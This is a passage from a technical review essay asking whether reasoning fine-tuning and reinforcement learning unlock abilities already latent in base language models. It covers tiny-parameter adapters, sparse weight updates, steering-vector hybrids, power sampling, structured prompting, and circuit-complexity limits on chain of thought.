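Each adapter produces one number per token, so Ward and colleagues could look up which text it responds to. One responded to the word "Wait" and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. The adapters responded more often than ordinary neurons to mathematical symbols and to phrases that organise reasoning. But a language model that graded the adapters found a single clear meaning in only 22% of them. The researchers also strengthened individual directions to test whether they caused the behaviour, but the results were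 inconclusive. They often had to use more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to keep backtracking. So they know roughly what some of the adapters detect, but not how the adapters improve the answers.

The adapters are small compared with the model, but not with the training set. They contain close to 10 million numbers, roughly 0.03% of the model's weight count, which take up about 160 million bits at 16 bits each. Ward and colleagues put the dataset at roughly 10 million tokens. At half a bit per token, the assumption used earlier for s1-like traces, the dataset carries about 5 million bits. Training doesn't use all 16 bits efficiently, but even at two bits per number the adapters could hold about 20 million bits, four times what the traces contain.

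The experiment therefore shows that most of the improvement doesn't need a complicated change to any one matrix, but the change could still be large enough to hold something new. Ruling that out would take adapters with far fewer than 300,000 numbers, because about 300,000 numbers at 16 bits each would match the information in the traces.

### Thirteen parameters

Ordinary LoRA can't shrink that far, because even at rank 1 each adapter is as long as the matrix's sides. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got around this by building the adapter out of the model's own weights. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts, ordered by how strongly each one affects the output. Morris and colleagues kept the two strongest parts of each matrix, written UΣVᵀ, and trained only a way of remixing them:

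W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable number. The method is called TinyLoRA.

They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 8,523 hard mathematics problems. The average in the last column covers six mathematics tests.

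| Trained parameters | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME24 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, which is too little to store much mathematics. This is much better evidence of unlocking than the rank-1 result. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already store the knowledge it needs, so that only its style has to change. Learning to write longer answers, for instance, might take very few parameters.

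The size of the gain is less certain. In a separate experiment, training 13 parameters on GSM8K itself, a set of grade-school math problems, reportedly raised the same model's score from 76% to 91%. But the table lists the untuned model at 88.2%, a score taken from another group's paper. Depending on which starting score is right, the gain is either 15 points or about 3.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *How Low Can You Go*. They trained the same instruction-tuned model with a slightly different form of TinyLoRA. With four parameters or fewer, its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 rose by at most 1.2 points, and even a normal LoRA added only 2.9 points on MATH500. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. But the normal LoRA, with millions of trainable parameters, gained about 3 points here, while full training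 gained nearly 14 in the other experiment, so much of the difference must come from how each group prompted and tested the model.

### Why demonstrations need larger updates

These results came from reinforcement learning, while LIMO and s1 used supervised fine-tuning. When Morris and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on written solutions to GSM8K's problems, it scored 83% with 13 trained parameters, compared with 91% after reinforcement learning, and 84% with 120, compared with 95%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters, and they estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance.

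They attribute this to how much information each method gives the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the attempts itself, so the only outside information is whether each one succeeded. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and less if the result is predictable. If the model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, the average is about 0.47 bits. At half a bit per token, a 5,000-token demonstration trace carries 2,500 bits. In the GSM8K experiment, the model made four attempts at each of about 7,500 problems, three times over. Those roughly 90,000 rewards carried at most as much information as 36 such traces.

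A reward also helps separate useful features from irrelevant ones, because it is higher when the model does something that helps, and the irrelevant differences cancel out over many attempts. A demonstration doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to learn to predict all of it. Morris and colleagues think this is why fine-tuning on demonstrations needs more trainable parameters.

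If they are right, the larger updates don't prove that fine-tuning teaches more mathematics, because much of the extra capacity may go to learning how the solutions are worded. But we can't assume the 13-parameter result applies to LIMO and s1, because a trace, unlike a reward, can show the model something it would never have tried. The small updates are good evidence that reinforcement learning can unlock a lot of performance. They don't show what fine-tuning on a thousand traces does, and the fine-tuning half of the comparison used short solutions to grade-school problems, not long traces.

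### One problem, many attempts

Reinforcement learning can also work with very little data. Morris and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Yiping Wang and others, 2025) for the finding that a single example can be enough in some settings. One problem can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so this looks like an even clearer case of unlocking than LIMO.

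The comparison can mislead because "one example" means one problem, which can still produce a lot of feedback. If a model makes 100 attempts at the same problem in each of 1,000 rounds, the rewards from those 100,000 attempts could carry up to 100,000 bits, although each reward carries almost no information once the model nearly always succeeds. The model also generates new text on every attempt, so it can practise checking its work or finishing within the token limit. It can't learn unrelated mathematics from the problem, so any improvement there must come from something it could already do, at least occasionally, or from skills it combined during practice.

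Other results for small updates start from models that had already learned a good deal after pretraining. *Tina* (2025) describes a family of models made by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning and LoRA. That model had already been fine-tuned on R1's traces, so whatever the adapters unlocked may not have come from pretraining. Morris and colleagues also cite *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), as evidence that rank-1 adapters can match full fine-tuning. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, so the point about the capacity of Ward and colleagues' adapters applies here too.

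### Better answers or steadier ones

Kulkarni and colleagues measured greedy accuracy, where the model always picks its most probable next token. They also measured sampled accuracy, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and averaged the results over four attempts. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, before and after reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems.

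| Trained parameters | GSM8K, sampled (%) | GSM8K, greedy (%) | MATH500, sampled (%) | MATH500, greedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 88.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
| 4 | 73.3 | 86.9 | 51.0 | 63.9 |
| 16 | 79.7 | 88.7 | 58.3 | 68.6 |

Tuning four parameters raised sampled accuracy by about eight points on both tests but didn't improve greedy accuracy. The tuned model produced its most probable answers more often when sampled, but those answers were no better than before. Without changing any weights, switching the untuned model from sampling to greedy decoding raises its GSM8K accuracy by more than either adapter raises sampled accuracy.

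This is unlocking in a very modest sense. It makes the tiny parameter counts less surprising, because a single number can control how random a model's choices are. But it doesn't explain every result. With four trained parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 9 points on GSM8K and 4 on MATH500 under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling.

Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced reinforcement learning with a black-box search, which tries a setting of the parameters, counts how many of 256 problems the model solves, and uses the counts so far to choose the next setting. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two parameters to set, the search began by scoring the unchanged model eight times and eight other settings once each. With the first setting it chose after that, the model already beat the final greedy accuracy of reinforcement learning on both GSM8K and MATH500. By then, the search had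 received 17 scores between 0 and 256, which is less than 140 bits of information.

So little feedback can't have taught the model arithmetic. The researchers gave this base model its problems in a chat format, so the feedback may mostly have helped it handle the prompt. That would still be unlocking, but it is very different from teaching a model to work through an AIME problem for 15,000 tokens.

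The gains also depend heavily on the starting model. Training four or fewer parameters with reinforcement learning changed the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and MATH500. A full-sized LoRA raised Llama's and Mistral's greedy accuracy on GSM8K by about 19 points, so those two models had room to improve. Morris and colleagues similarly found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and that larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. They suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the 13-parameter result is better evidence about Qwen's training data than about how much a model has to change to learn to reason.

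### Sparse updates and dense ones

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after training that could change any weight. Reinforcement learning and preference training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

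In two cases, the researchers then repeated the training from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Training evidently didn't need to change the other weights, because the resulting model was nearly identical to the one from the first run and scored slightly higher on MATH500 (72.2% compared with 69.8%).

These sparse updates differ from low-rank ones. The changes to a typical matrix had more than 99% of the highest possible rank, so no small adapter could reproduce them exactly. A sparse update can also change many weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, kept 86% of its weights unchanged, but the other 14% come to about 94 billion.

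Some of the sparsity may also come from rounding. The models store their weights in a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so a much smaller change to such a weight disappears when the model is saved. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Many of these weights may have received updates too small for the format to store.

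Their most useful experiment for the dispute over traces tested why fine-tuning sometimes leaves most weights unchanged. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers it had written itself, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on text from elsewhere, only 6.8% stayed the same. Preference training on unfamiliar text left less than 10% the same. They conclude that the main cause of this sparsity is training on text close to what the model would already write, regardless of the training method.

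LIMO's and s1's long traces were very different from the short answers that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't examine LIMO or s1, but their results suggest that full fine-tuning on such traces changes most of the weights. So even if sparse updates are evidence that reinforcement learning unlocks abilities, the same argument may not apply to fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces.

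The dense updates don't prove that the model learned something new, either. Ward and colleagues recovered most of the gain with rank-1 adapters, so full fine-tuning may change billions of weights more than it needs to. The layers that change most also may not be the ones that matter most for the gain. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that ordinary instruction tuning changes a model's last layers the most. But when they trained adapters in only part of OLMo2-7B, the middle layers gave the best result, with a score of 37.5% on GSM8K compared with 28% when every layer had an adapter. Training only the first or last fifth of the layers made the model worse.

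### Adding an update to another model

If an update only triggers an ability that came from pretraining, it might also work in a different model with the same pretraining. Researchers can test this by subtracting a model's original weights, θ, from its fine-tuned weights, θ*, and adding the difference to a second model, θ₂:

θ₂′ = θ₂ + λ(θ* − θ)

The difference is known as a task vector, and λ sets how strongly to apply it. The models' matrices must have the same shapes, which rules out most pairs from different families. Even when the shapes match, two models that start from different random weights will generally represent the same feature in different directions, so an update that produces self-checking in one could be meaningless in the other.

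A natural test for s1 would be to add the weight changes from fine-tuning to the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which has the same pretraining as the instruction-tuned version but none of its later training. If the base model improved as much, the gain wouldn't depend on Alibaba's instruction tuning, and that would remove one uncertainty in the original experiment. The test still wouldn't show whether fine-tuning unlocked an old method or taught a new one, because the weight changes would transfer either equally well, provided that both models had the skills the method uses.

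Mukherjee and colleagues found a weaker form of transfer, in which two copies of the same model tended to change in the same weights despite being trained with different data, random seeds and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in the first copy, 59% also changed in the second, compared with 23% expected by chance. Of those that changed in the second, 33% also changed in the first, compared with 13% expected by chance. The starting model therefore partly determines which weights change. This could mean that it contains a reusable circuit for the behaviour, but rounding might also produce some of the overlap, since small changes are more likely to register in weights close to zero.

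### What 26 bytes can say

The changes in these experiments are small in different senses. TinyLoRA trains as few as 13 numbers, but they alter practically every weight in the matrices it adapts. Reinforcement learning without an adapter leaves most weights unchanged, but changes the rest in a complicated way. Neither the number of trained parameters nor the number of changed weights measures how differently the model behaves. A rank-1 adapter doubled Qwen's AIME24 score, and adding a steering vector to a model's activations can change how it reasons without changing any weights.

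A small update can also teach something new if the missing piece is small. At one byte per character, the phrase "check each step, then redo" takes up 26 bytes, the same as Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters. A student who had learned algebra but never thought to check an answer might improve a lot after reading it. The phrase contains no algebra and works only because the student already knows what a step is and how to check one, but checking would still be a new habit.

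TinyLoRA depends on the model in the same way. Its 26 bytes store only 13 numbers, which specify how to remix directions that the model already uses heavily. They don't include the matrices U, Σ and V, which come from the model's own weights, or the random matrices, which a computer can regenerate. The result is therefore strong evidence for latent knowledge, and probably for latent steps. It is weaker evidence for latent competence, because an instruction to try, check and start over can be very short.

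## What can be drawn from a frozen base model

If a base model already has the competence that fine-tuning seems to add, researchers should be able to bring it out without changing any weights. They can try prompting the model, adding to its internal activations as it writes, or changing how they choose among its possible answers. The evidence is stronger when these methods recover more of the gain from fine-tuning and rely less on help from a model that has already learned to reason at length.

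### A direction for each kind of step

As a language model processes a token, each layer passes on a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. A steering vector, v, is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activation, h, with a chosen strength, α:

h′ = h + αv

A suitable vector changes the model's behaviour, for instance by making it check its last result. Zhu and colleagues used a single direction for reflection to close about a quarter of the gap to a distilled model. Reasoning models also plan, restate problems and split them into cases, so *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) looked for a separate direction for each kind of step.

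To avoid choosing the kinds of step themselves, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that describes an activation as a combination of a few reusable features:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation and z is the list of feature values, of which TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training brings the reconstruction, x̂, as close to x as possible. Researchers usually use thousands of features. Venhoff and colleagues used between 5 and 50, with three active at a time, so that each feature had to cover a broad type of sentence.

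They trained the autoencoders on 430,122 sentences that reasoning models had written in answer to exam questions, and 10 to 20 features described these sentences fairly well. A language model then gave each feature a name, such as "Problem Decomposition". The features seem stable, since about 93% of them matched when they retrained one autoencoder with different random seeds. The names are less certain, because a person who independently named 15 of the features gave eight the same meaning and six a partly similar one.

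### A hybrid of two models

The group revised its method for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. A base model now reads a solution written by a reasoning model and predicts each token from those before it. Where its top prediction differs from the actual token, the autoencoder assigns that position to a category. Training then adjusts the category's vector so that adding it makes the reasoning model's token more likely. A second small network learns to set the strength, α, from the base model's activation. The training questions include 5,000 from the MATH dataset but none from MATH500.

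The base model then answers new questions with its weights unchanged. The reasoning model reads along, and its activations determine which category's vector to apply. Depending on the pair of models and the test, the hybrid steers between about 5% and 29% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the share of the accuracy gap that it recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

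If the base model scores 60%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 75%, the recovery is 75%.

In one example, the problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model gets it wrong. The hybrid first gets 1, rejects it as too low, and then tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer, 17. It doesn't prove that 17 is the maximum. But fine-tuning on LIMO's traces is supposed to teach a model to reject a result and try something else, and here a frozen base model did that with steering.

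### Reinforcement learning and distillation come apart

The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning and have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. For four of DeepSeek's distilled models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the reported average was 11%, though the individual results average closer to 8.5%. Recovery was higher for the larger distilled models, at roughly 15% to 20% for those with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

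Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation gives it new ones. LIMO and s1 also trained on a stronger model's traces, so this interpretation counts against the view that their fine-tuning unlocked knowledge from pretraining.

The paper's title predates this finding. The first version, from 2025, has the same title and suggests that distillation "may primarily be teaching smaller models *when* to deploy various reasoning strategies". Its results on MATH500 fitted that suggestion better:

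| Base model | Reasoning model | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek distilled | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek distilled | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek distilled | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek distilled | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 |

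For the two larger distilled models, the recovery fell from nearly 60% to no more than about 20% when the method changed. The change in how the steering strength is set probably contributed a lot to this fall. The first version tried several strengths at each point and kept whichever resulting token the reasoning model gave the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore influenced the choice of words as well as the kind of step, so some of the recovered accuracy may have come from it rather than from the base model. In the revised version, the strength depends on the base model's activation. The prompts and training questions also changed, so it is uncertain whether the new way of setting the strength explains the whole fall.

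### Does distillation build new mechanisms?

The revised result is hard to interpret because low recovery can mean either that the base model lacks a mechanism or that the vectors failed to activate it. Venhoff and colleagues concede that weak vectors may be responsible.

There are some signs that they are. The solutions used to train the vectors stopped at 2,048 tokens. If DeepSeek's distilled models write solutions as long as those of the student that Li, Cao and colleagues trained on QwQ's traces, the training data left out the later part of many solutions, where a model is more likely to be recovering from a failed approach.

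Some vectors were also used far more than others. With the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH500, 82% of the steering went to restating the problem, 17% to remarks about the model's own thinking, and less than 1% to calculation. With the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model, the steering covered several kinds of calculation and case analysis. But recovery was still low for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, even though its steering was also varied, with 41% on evaluating expressions. Poorly distributed steering can therefore be only part of the explanation for low recovery.

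A difference in training data may explain more. An Open-Reasoner-Zero model learned from solutions it generated itself, so a few vectors may be enough to reproduce most of what training changed. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from a very large set of R1's solutions, and 10 or 20 vectors in one layer may be too few to reproduce everything they learned, including many patterns of phrasing.

Venhoff and colleagues did not test LIMO or s1. Both were trained on about a thousandth as many traces as DeepSeek's models, so fine-tuning may have changed them in a simpler way. Ward, Riechers and Shai's rank-1 adapters recovered most of s1's gains, but they acted in every layer rather than just one. Applying the hybrid method to s1 would be a useful test if it allowed much longer answers and included AIME problems. Venhoff and colleagues' revised paper used only GSM8K and problems from MATH, which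 are mostly easier than those on which LIMO and s1 gained most.

### What the reasoning model supplies

The 76% figure is good evidence that the base model can already carry out individual reasoning steps, but much weaker evidence that it can already reason competently, because the reasoning model chooses the steps. If a model needs further training to learn when to take each step, it didn't already have that competence.

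The reasoning model's choices can also carry a lot of information. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors hold too little to produce suitable words for hundreds of different problems, which is true, but every answer also comes with a new sequence of choices. If the hybrid steers 12% of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer, choosing among 15 categories each time, specifying which tokens to steer takes up to about 530 bits, and specifying the categories takes up to another 470. An AIME answer takes only about 10 bits. The reasoning model has solved many similar problems, so its choices could guide the base model to a solution it wouldn't have found alone, even though they don't encode the answer itself.

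The control tests in the first version, which ran Qwen2.5-32B steered by QwQ on MATH500, indicate roughly how much the timing matters. Besides the category vectors, this version had a general vector, trained on whole solutions to capture what they have in common, such as writing in the first person.

| Steering | MATH500 (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 0 |
| General vector only | 76.8 | 58 |
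| General vector, plus random directions | 77.2 | 60 |
| General vector, plus category vectors at random | 77.8 | 63 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 | 91 |

The category vectors help only when the hybrid applies them at the right time, which supports the paper's argument. But the general vector, which needs no timing decision, accounts for well over half of the recovered gap. Most of this gain therefore looks more like a change in style, or perhaps in how fully the model writes out its work, than like learning when to use particular steps. The control tests in the revised paper cover only models trained with reinforcement learning, so they don't help explain the low figure for distilled models.

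The starting scores also depend on the prompt. In the revised experiment, the base model gets only the question and a cue to answer, while the reasoning model is told to work step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. But a better prompt might close some of the gap, as with Olmo3 32B on grade-school problems.

### Old representations with a new use

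Another possibility is that fine-tuning creates new behaviour by repurposing representations that pretraining had already produced. Jake Ward, Chuqiao Lin and others infer this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), which investigates the origin of backtracking. They found directions in a base model's activations that steer a reasoning model's behaviour.

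This differs from the hybrid experiment, in which the vectors have to work in the base model. A direction that exists before fine-tuning may have had another role, such as marking uncertainty or a change of subject. If fine-tuning connects it to starting again, supporters of unlocking and supporters of new learning can both cite the result, because fine-tuning has added a new connection to an existing representation.

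A model can also behave like a reasoning model without reasoning well. For *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label the behaviours in 15,282 answers from 15 models. Reasoning models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty much more often than comparable instruction-tuned models. Yet answers that expressed uncertainty were less likely to be correct than those that didn't, and answers that tested hypotheses were about as likely to be correct as those that didn't.

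These are correlations, and a model may express doubt because a problem is hard. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 250 MATH500 problems from the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, then compared answers to the same problem. In the reasoning model, answers with a self-correction were 27 percentage points more likely to be right than answers without one. In the instruction-tuned model, the difference was 8 points. If training only made self-correction more frequent, we might expect self-correction to help both models about equally. The result suggests that the reasoning model is better at noticing or repairing its mistakes, though it might also be correcting different kinds of mistakes.

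### Where the next word differs

Comparing two models token by token gives a rough idea of which decisions training has changed. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes solutions written by DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model and checks, at every position, whether a smaller model given the preceding text would have chosen the same next token.

The untuned 1.5-billion-parameter models differed from the reasoning model most often on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The differences were concentrated at the beginnings of sentences, and their rate fell from about 40% on the first token to about 15% within a few more. This fits the idea that the reasoning model differs mainly in which step it takes next, and that an ordinary model can often continue once the step has begun.

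As the solution grew longer, the disagreement dropped to about 20% and then rose again to around 30%. By contrast, the disagreement between an instruction-tuned model and its base model fell and stayed low, presumably because the earlier text showed the base model what kind of response to continue. The researchers conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions.

The difference in size between the models probably doesn't explain this result, because DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed closely with the large one throughout. Training on similar traces evidently mattered more than size for predicting the next word, but not necessarily for solving the problem, since a model can agree on nearly every word and still get the one decisive number wrong.

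Li, Yang and colleagues also built a decoding method in which the large model starts each sentence and a weaker one finishes it. It kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance while using 30% to 50% less computation. But the weaker models could include the distilled one, so the figures don't show how well an untuned model can finish the sentences.

### Patterns across whole solutions

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared how models' activations change from sentence to sentence. They compressed the activation at the end of each sentence into a short list of numbers, z, and assumed that the model is always in one of a few hidden states. Each state, s, has its own rule for predicting the next list:

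z_next = A_s z + b_s + noise

They fitted the states to four base models and their reasoning counterparts, then measured how many states each model used and how often it stayed in the same state from one sentence to the next. They also measured how far the chances of moving between states were from uniform, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pair | States used, base → reasoning | Chance of staying | Distance from uniform |
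|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

The states persist clearly longer only in the Llama pair and, to a lesser degree, the largest Qwen pair. Harrasse and colleagues rely more on the last column, distance from uniform, which rises in every pair but adds little to the other two columns. If a model rarely moves to any particular other state, this distance is the chance of staying minus 1/K, where K is the number of states. With K taken from the table, the formula comes within 0.02 of all eight values in the column. The experiment therefore found that some reasoning models use more states and others stay in them longer.

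The difference remained on problems that both models solved, so it isn't just a sign of correct answers. Shuffling the sentences destroyed the pattern, which suggests that the states reflect the order of the reasoning. But each model wrote its own solutions, and a distilled model's solutions read very differently from a base model's, so the difference in states could come from style.

The researchers also transplanted the pattern by periodically nudging a base model's activations towards the changes typical of the reasoning model. They report that this helped on hard problems the base model had consistently failed. That would be evidence for latent ability, although, as with the hybrid, the guidance comes from a reasoning model. Choosing only failed problems also favours the transplant, because the score on them can only stay the same or go up.

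### Sampling without a teacher

A test that uses only the base model avoids this difficulty. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du sample from a sharpened version of the base model's own distribution, a method also called power sampling. If p(y) is the probability of a complete answer y, the sharpened probability is

p_α(y) ∝ p(y)^α

with α greater than 1. Answers that were already likely become more so. If one answer is twice as likely as another, it becomes 16 times as likely when α is 4.

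Sharpening whole answers is different from making each token less random. Suppose a model begins with approach A 40% of the time and approach B 60% of the time. Approach A always leads to the same solution, while B leads to one of ten equally likely solutions. With α at 4, sharpening only the first choice raises the chance of B to about 84%. Sharpening whole answers instead raises the chance of A to more than 99%, because its one solution has a probability of 0.4 and each of B's has only 0.06. The method therefore favours first steps that the model can complete with confidence.

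*NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Karan and Du showed that extra sampling of this kind can raise a base model to the single-attempt accuracy of its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. The method has no teacher to suggest steps or grader to mark attempts, so the improvement has to come from the base model. In Li and Liu's terms, it only reweights p, using the model's own confidence in place of a reward. This result is some of the cleanest evidence that reinforcement learning unlocks existing ability, and it agrees with the high recovery for models trained with reinforcement learning in the hybrid experiment.

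We can learn less about LIMO and s1 from sharpening. It can't help when the model is more confident in a wrong solution than in the right one, and it makes very rare solutions rarer. If a problem needs a solution that is much longer than the untuned Qwen model's usual answers and changes course several times, sharpening will probably not produce it.

### Where structured prompting stops working

Prompts can also organise a model's work without a teacher. At each step in the NeuReasoner system, a single model chooses two specialised prompts, one for the kind of thinking needed, such as logic or interpreting language, and one for the next move, such as splitting up the question or checking an answer. It runs the two prompts separately, reads the results, and either continues or answers.

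Javadov and colleagues tested this on three sizes of Qwen3, which can answer directly or write out long reasoning first. They applied their prompts with reasoning turned off and compared the results with the models' performance with reasoning turned on. Seven tasks from psychology experiments made up most of their tests. On these tasks, random choices score 0 and human performance scores 1.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
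|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | −0.41 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Thinking on | 1.03 | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| Thinking off, with NeuReasoner | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.82 |

The prompts matched or beat the thinking mode on tasks that involve updating probabilities and learning from rewards. They did worse on a task where the model pumps up a balloon for points and has to stop before it bursts, and on one where it repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs drift over time. Javadov and colleagues conclude that handling risk and uncertainty is harder to elicit than calculation or probabilistic reasoning.

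The averages are very noisy. The 14-billion-parameter model with thinking off scored far above the 32-billion-parameter one, and some tasks consisted of a single session. The prompts also required 11 to 39 model calls per decision. To check whether the extra computation explained the results, the researchers used the same number of calls on the 8B and 32B models either to take a vote among independent answers or to revise one answer repeatedly. NeuReasoner did better on most tasks, so the structure of the prompts seems to matter.

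With NeuReasoner, Qwen3-32B matched or exceeded its own thinking mode on AIME, MATH500 and another set of competition math problems. But the model could also run Python programs in those tests, and running Python can replace a lot of difficult reasoning.

A more serious problem is that Qwen3 with thinking turned off isn't a base model. Both modes use the same weights, which have already been through the training that produced the thinking mode, so the prompts may be bringing out what the model learned in that training. The experiment shows what structured prompting can get from a post-trained model. Finding out how much of that comes from pretraining would require running the same prompts on a checkpoint from before post-training.

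## Whether longer thinking counts as unlocking or creating

Fine-tuning on long traces makes a model write much more. After Li, Cao and colleagues trained their student model on QwQ's traces, its AIME24 answers were about 19 times as long as before. Its computation per problem grew by about the same factor, and some of its higher score must come from this extra computation. It is less clear whether solving problems with more computation counts as using an ability the model already had. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, describes fairly precisely what the extra tokens can do.

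### Answering without written steps

Language models of this kind are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers (64 in Qwen2.5-32B). Each layer works on all the tokens at once, so a result can depend only on results from earlier layers. If the model has to answer immediately, its depth limits how many operations it can do one after another, however long the problem is.

Theorists compare such a model to a circuit, a network of simple gates whose depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a moderate number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. Real models also round their numbers after each operation. *Chain of Thought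 Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with a fixed number of digits, a model of fixed depth is weaker still and can't tell whether a long enough string contains an odd or an even number of ones.

Tracking the order of five cards through a list of rearrangements seems to need more depth. If the cards start as ABCDE, swapping the first two gives BACDE, moving the last card to the front then gives EBACD, and reversing the first three gives ABECD. Anyone can follow a thousand such instructions by writing down the new order after each one. But no one knows a circuit of fixed depth that finds the final order for lists of any length. If one existed, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, a class that contains it. Most complexity theorists believe the two are different, but no one has proved it. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports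 that a transformer with only one or two layers can solve the problem if it writes the intermediate orders.

The limit applies to lists that can grow without bound. A deep model could merge each pair of neighbouring instructions into one, then repeat, which would reduce 1,000 instructions to one in ten rounds. With 64 layers, it could in principle handle long lists without writing out any steps. So the theory doesn't prove that any particular AIME problem is too hard for Qwen2.5 to answer immediately.

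### What written steps add

When a model writes a token, it can read that token on the next pass, which starts again from the first layer. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues use this to prove that a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output. The model's position encodings, which mark each token's place in the text, also store which gate comes next and where to find its inputs. Attention, the part of a layer that looks up earlier tokens, retrieves those inputs, and the rest of the layer computes the result. The circuit can have any depth because the model can use each written result as an input on later passes.

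They then trained small transformers from scratch on the five-card problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one card out of five. Models that wrote the running order solved the problem well. A third group learned to predict the running order at every position but couldn't read its own predictions back. These models received the same information in training and still failed, so the benefit came from the extra computation rather than from more informative training data.

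Other results relate the number of written steps to the problems a model can solve. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved early results of this kind, including one for a modular arithmetic problem that a transformer probably can't solve without written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a more general account:

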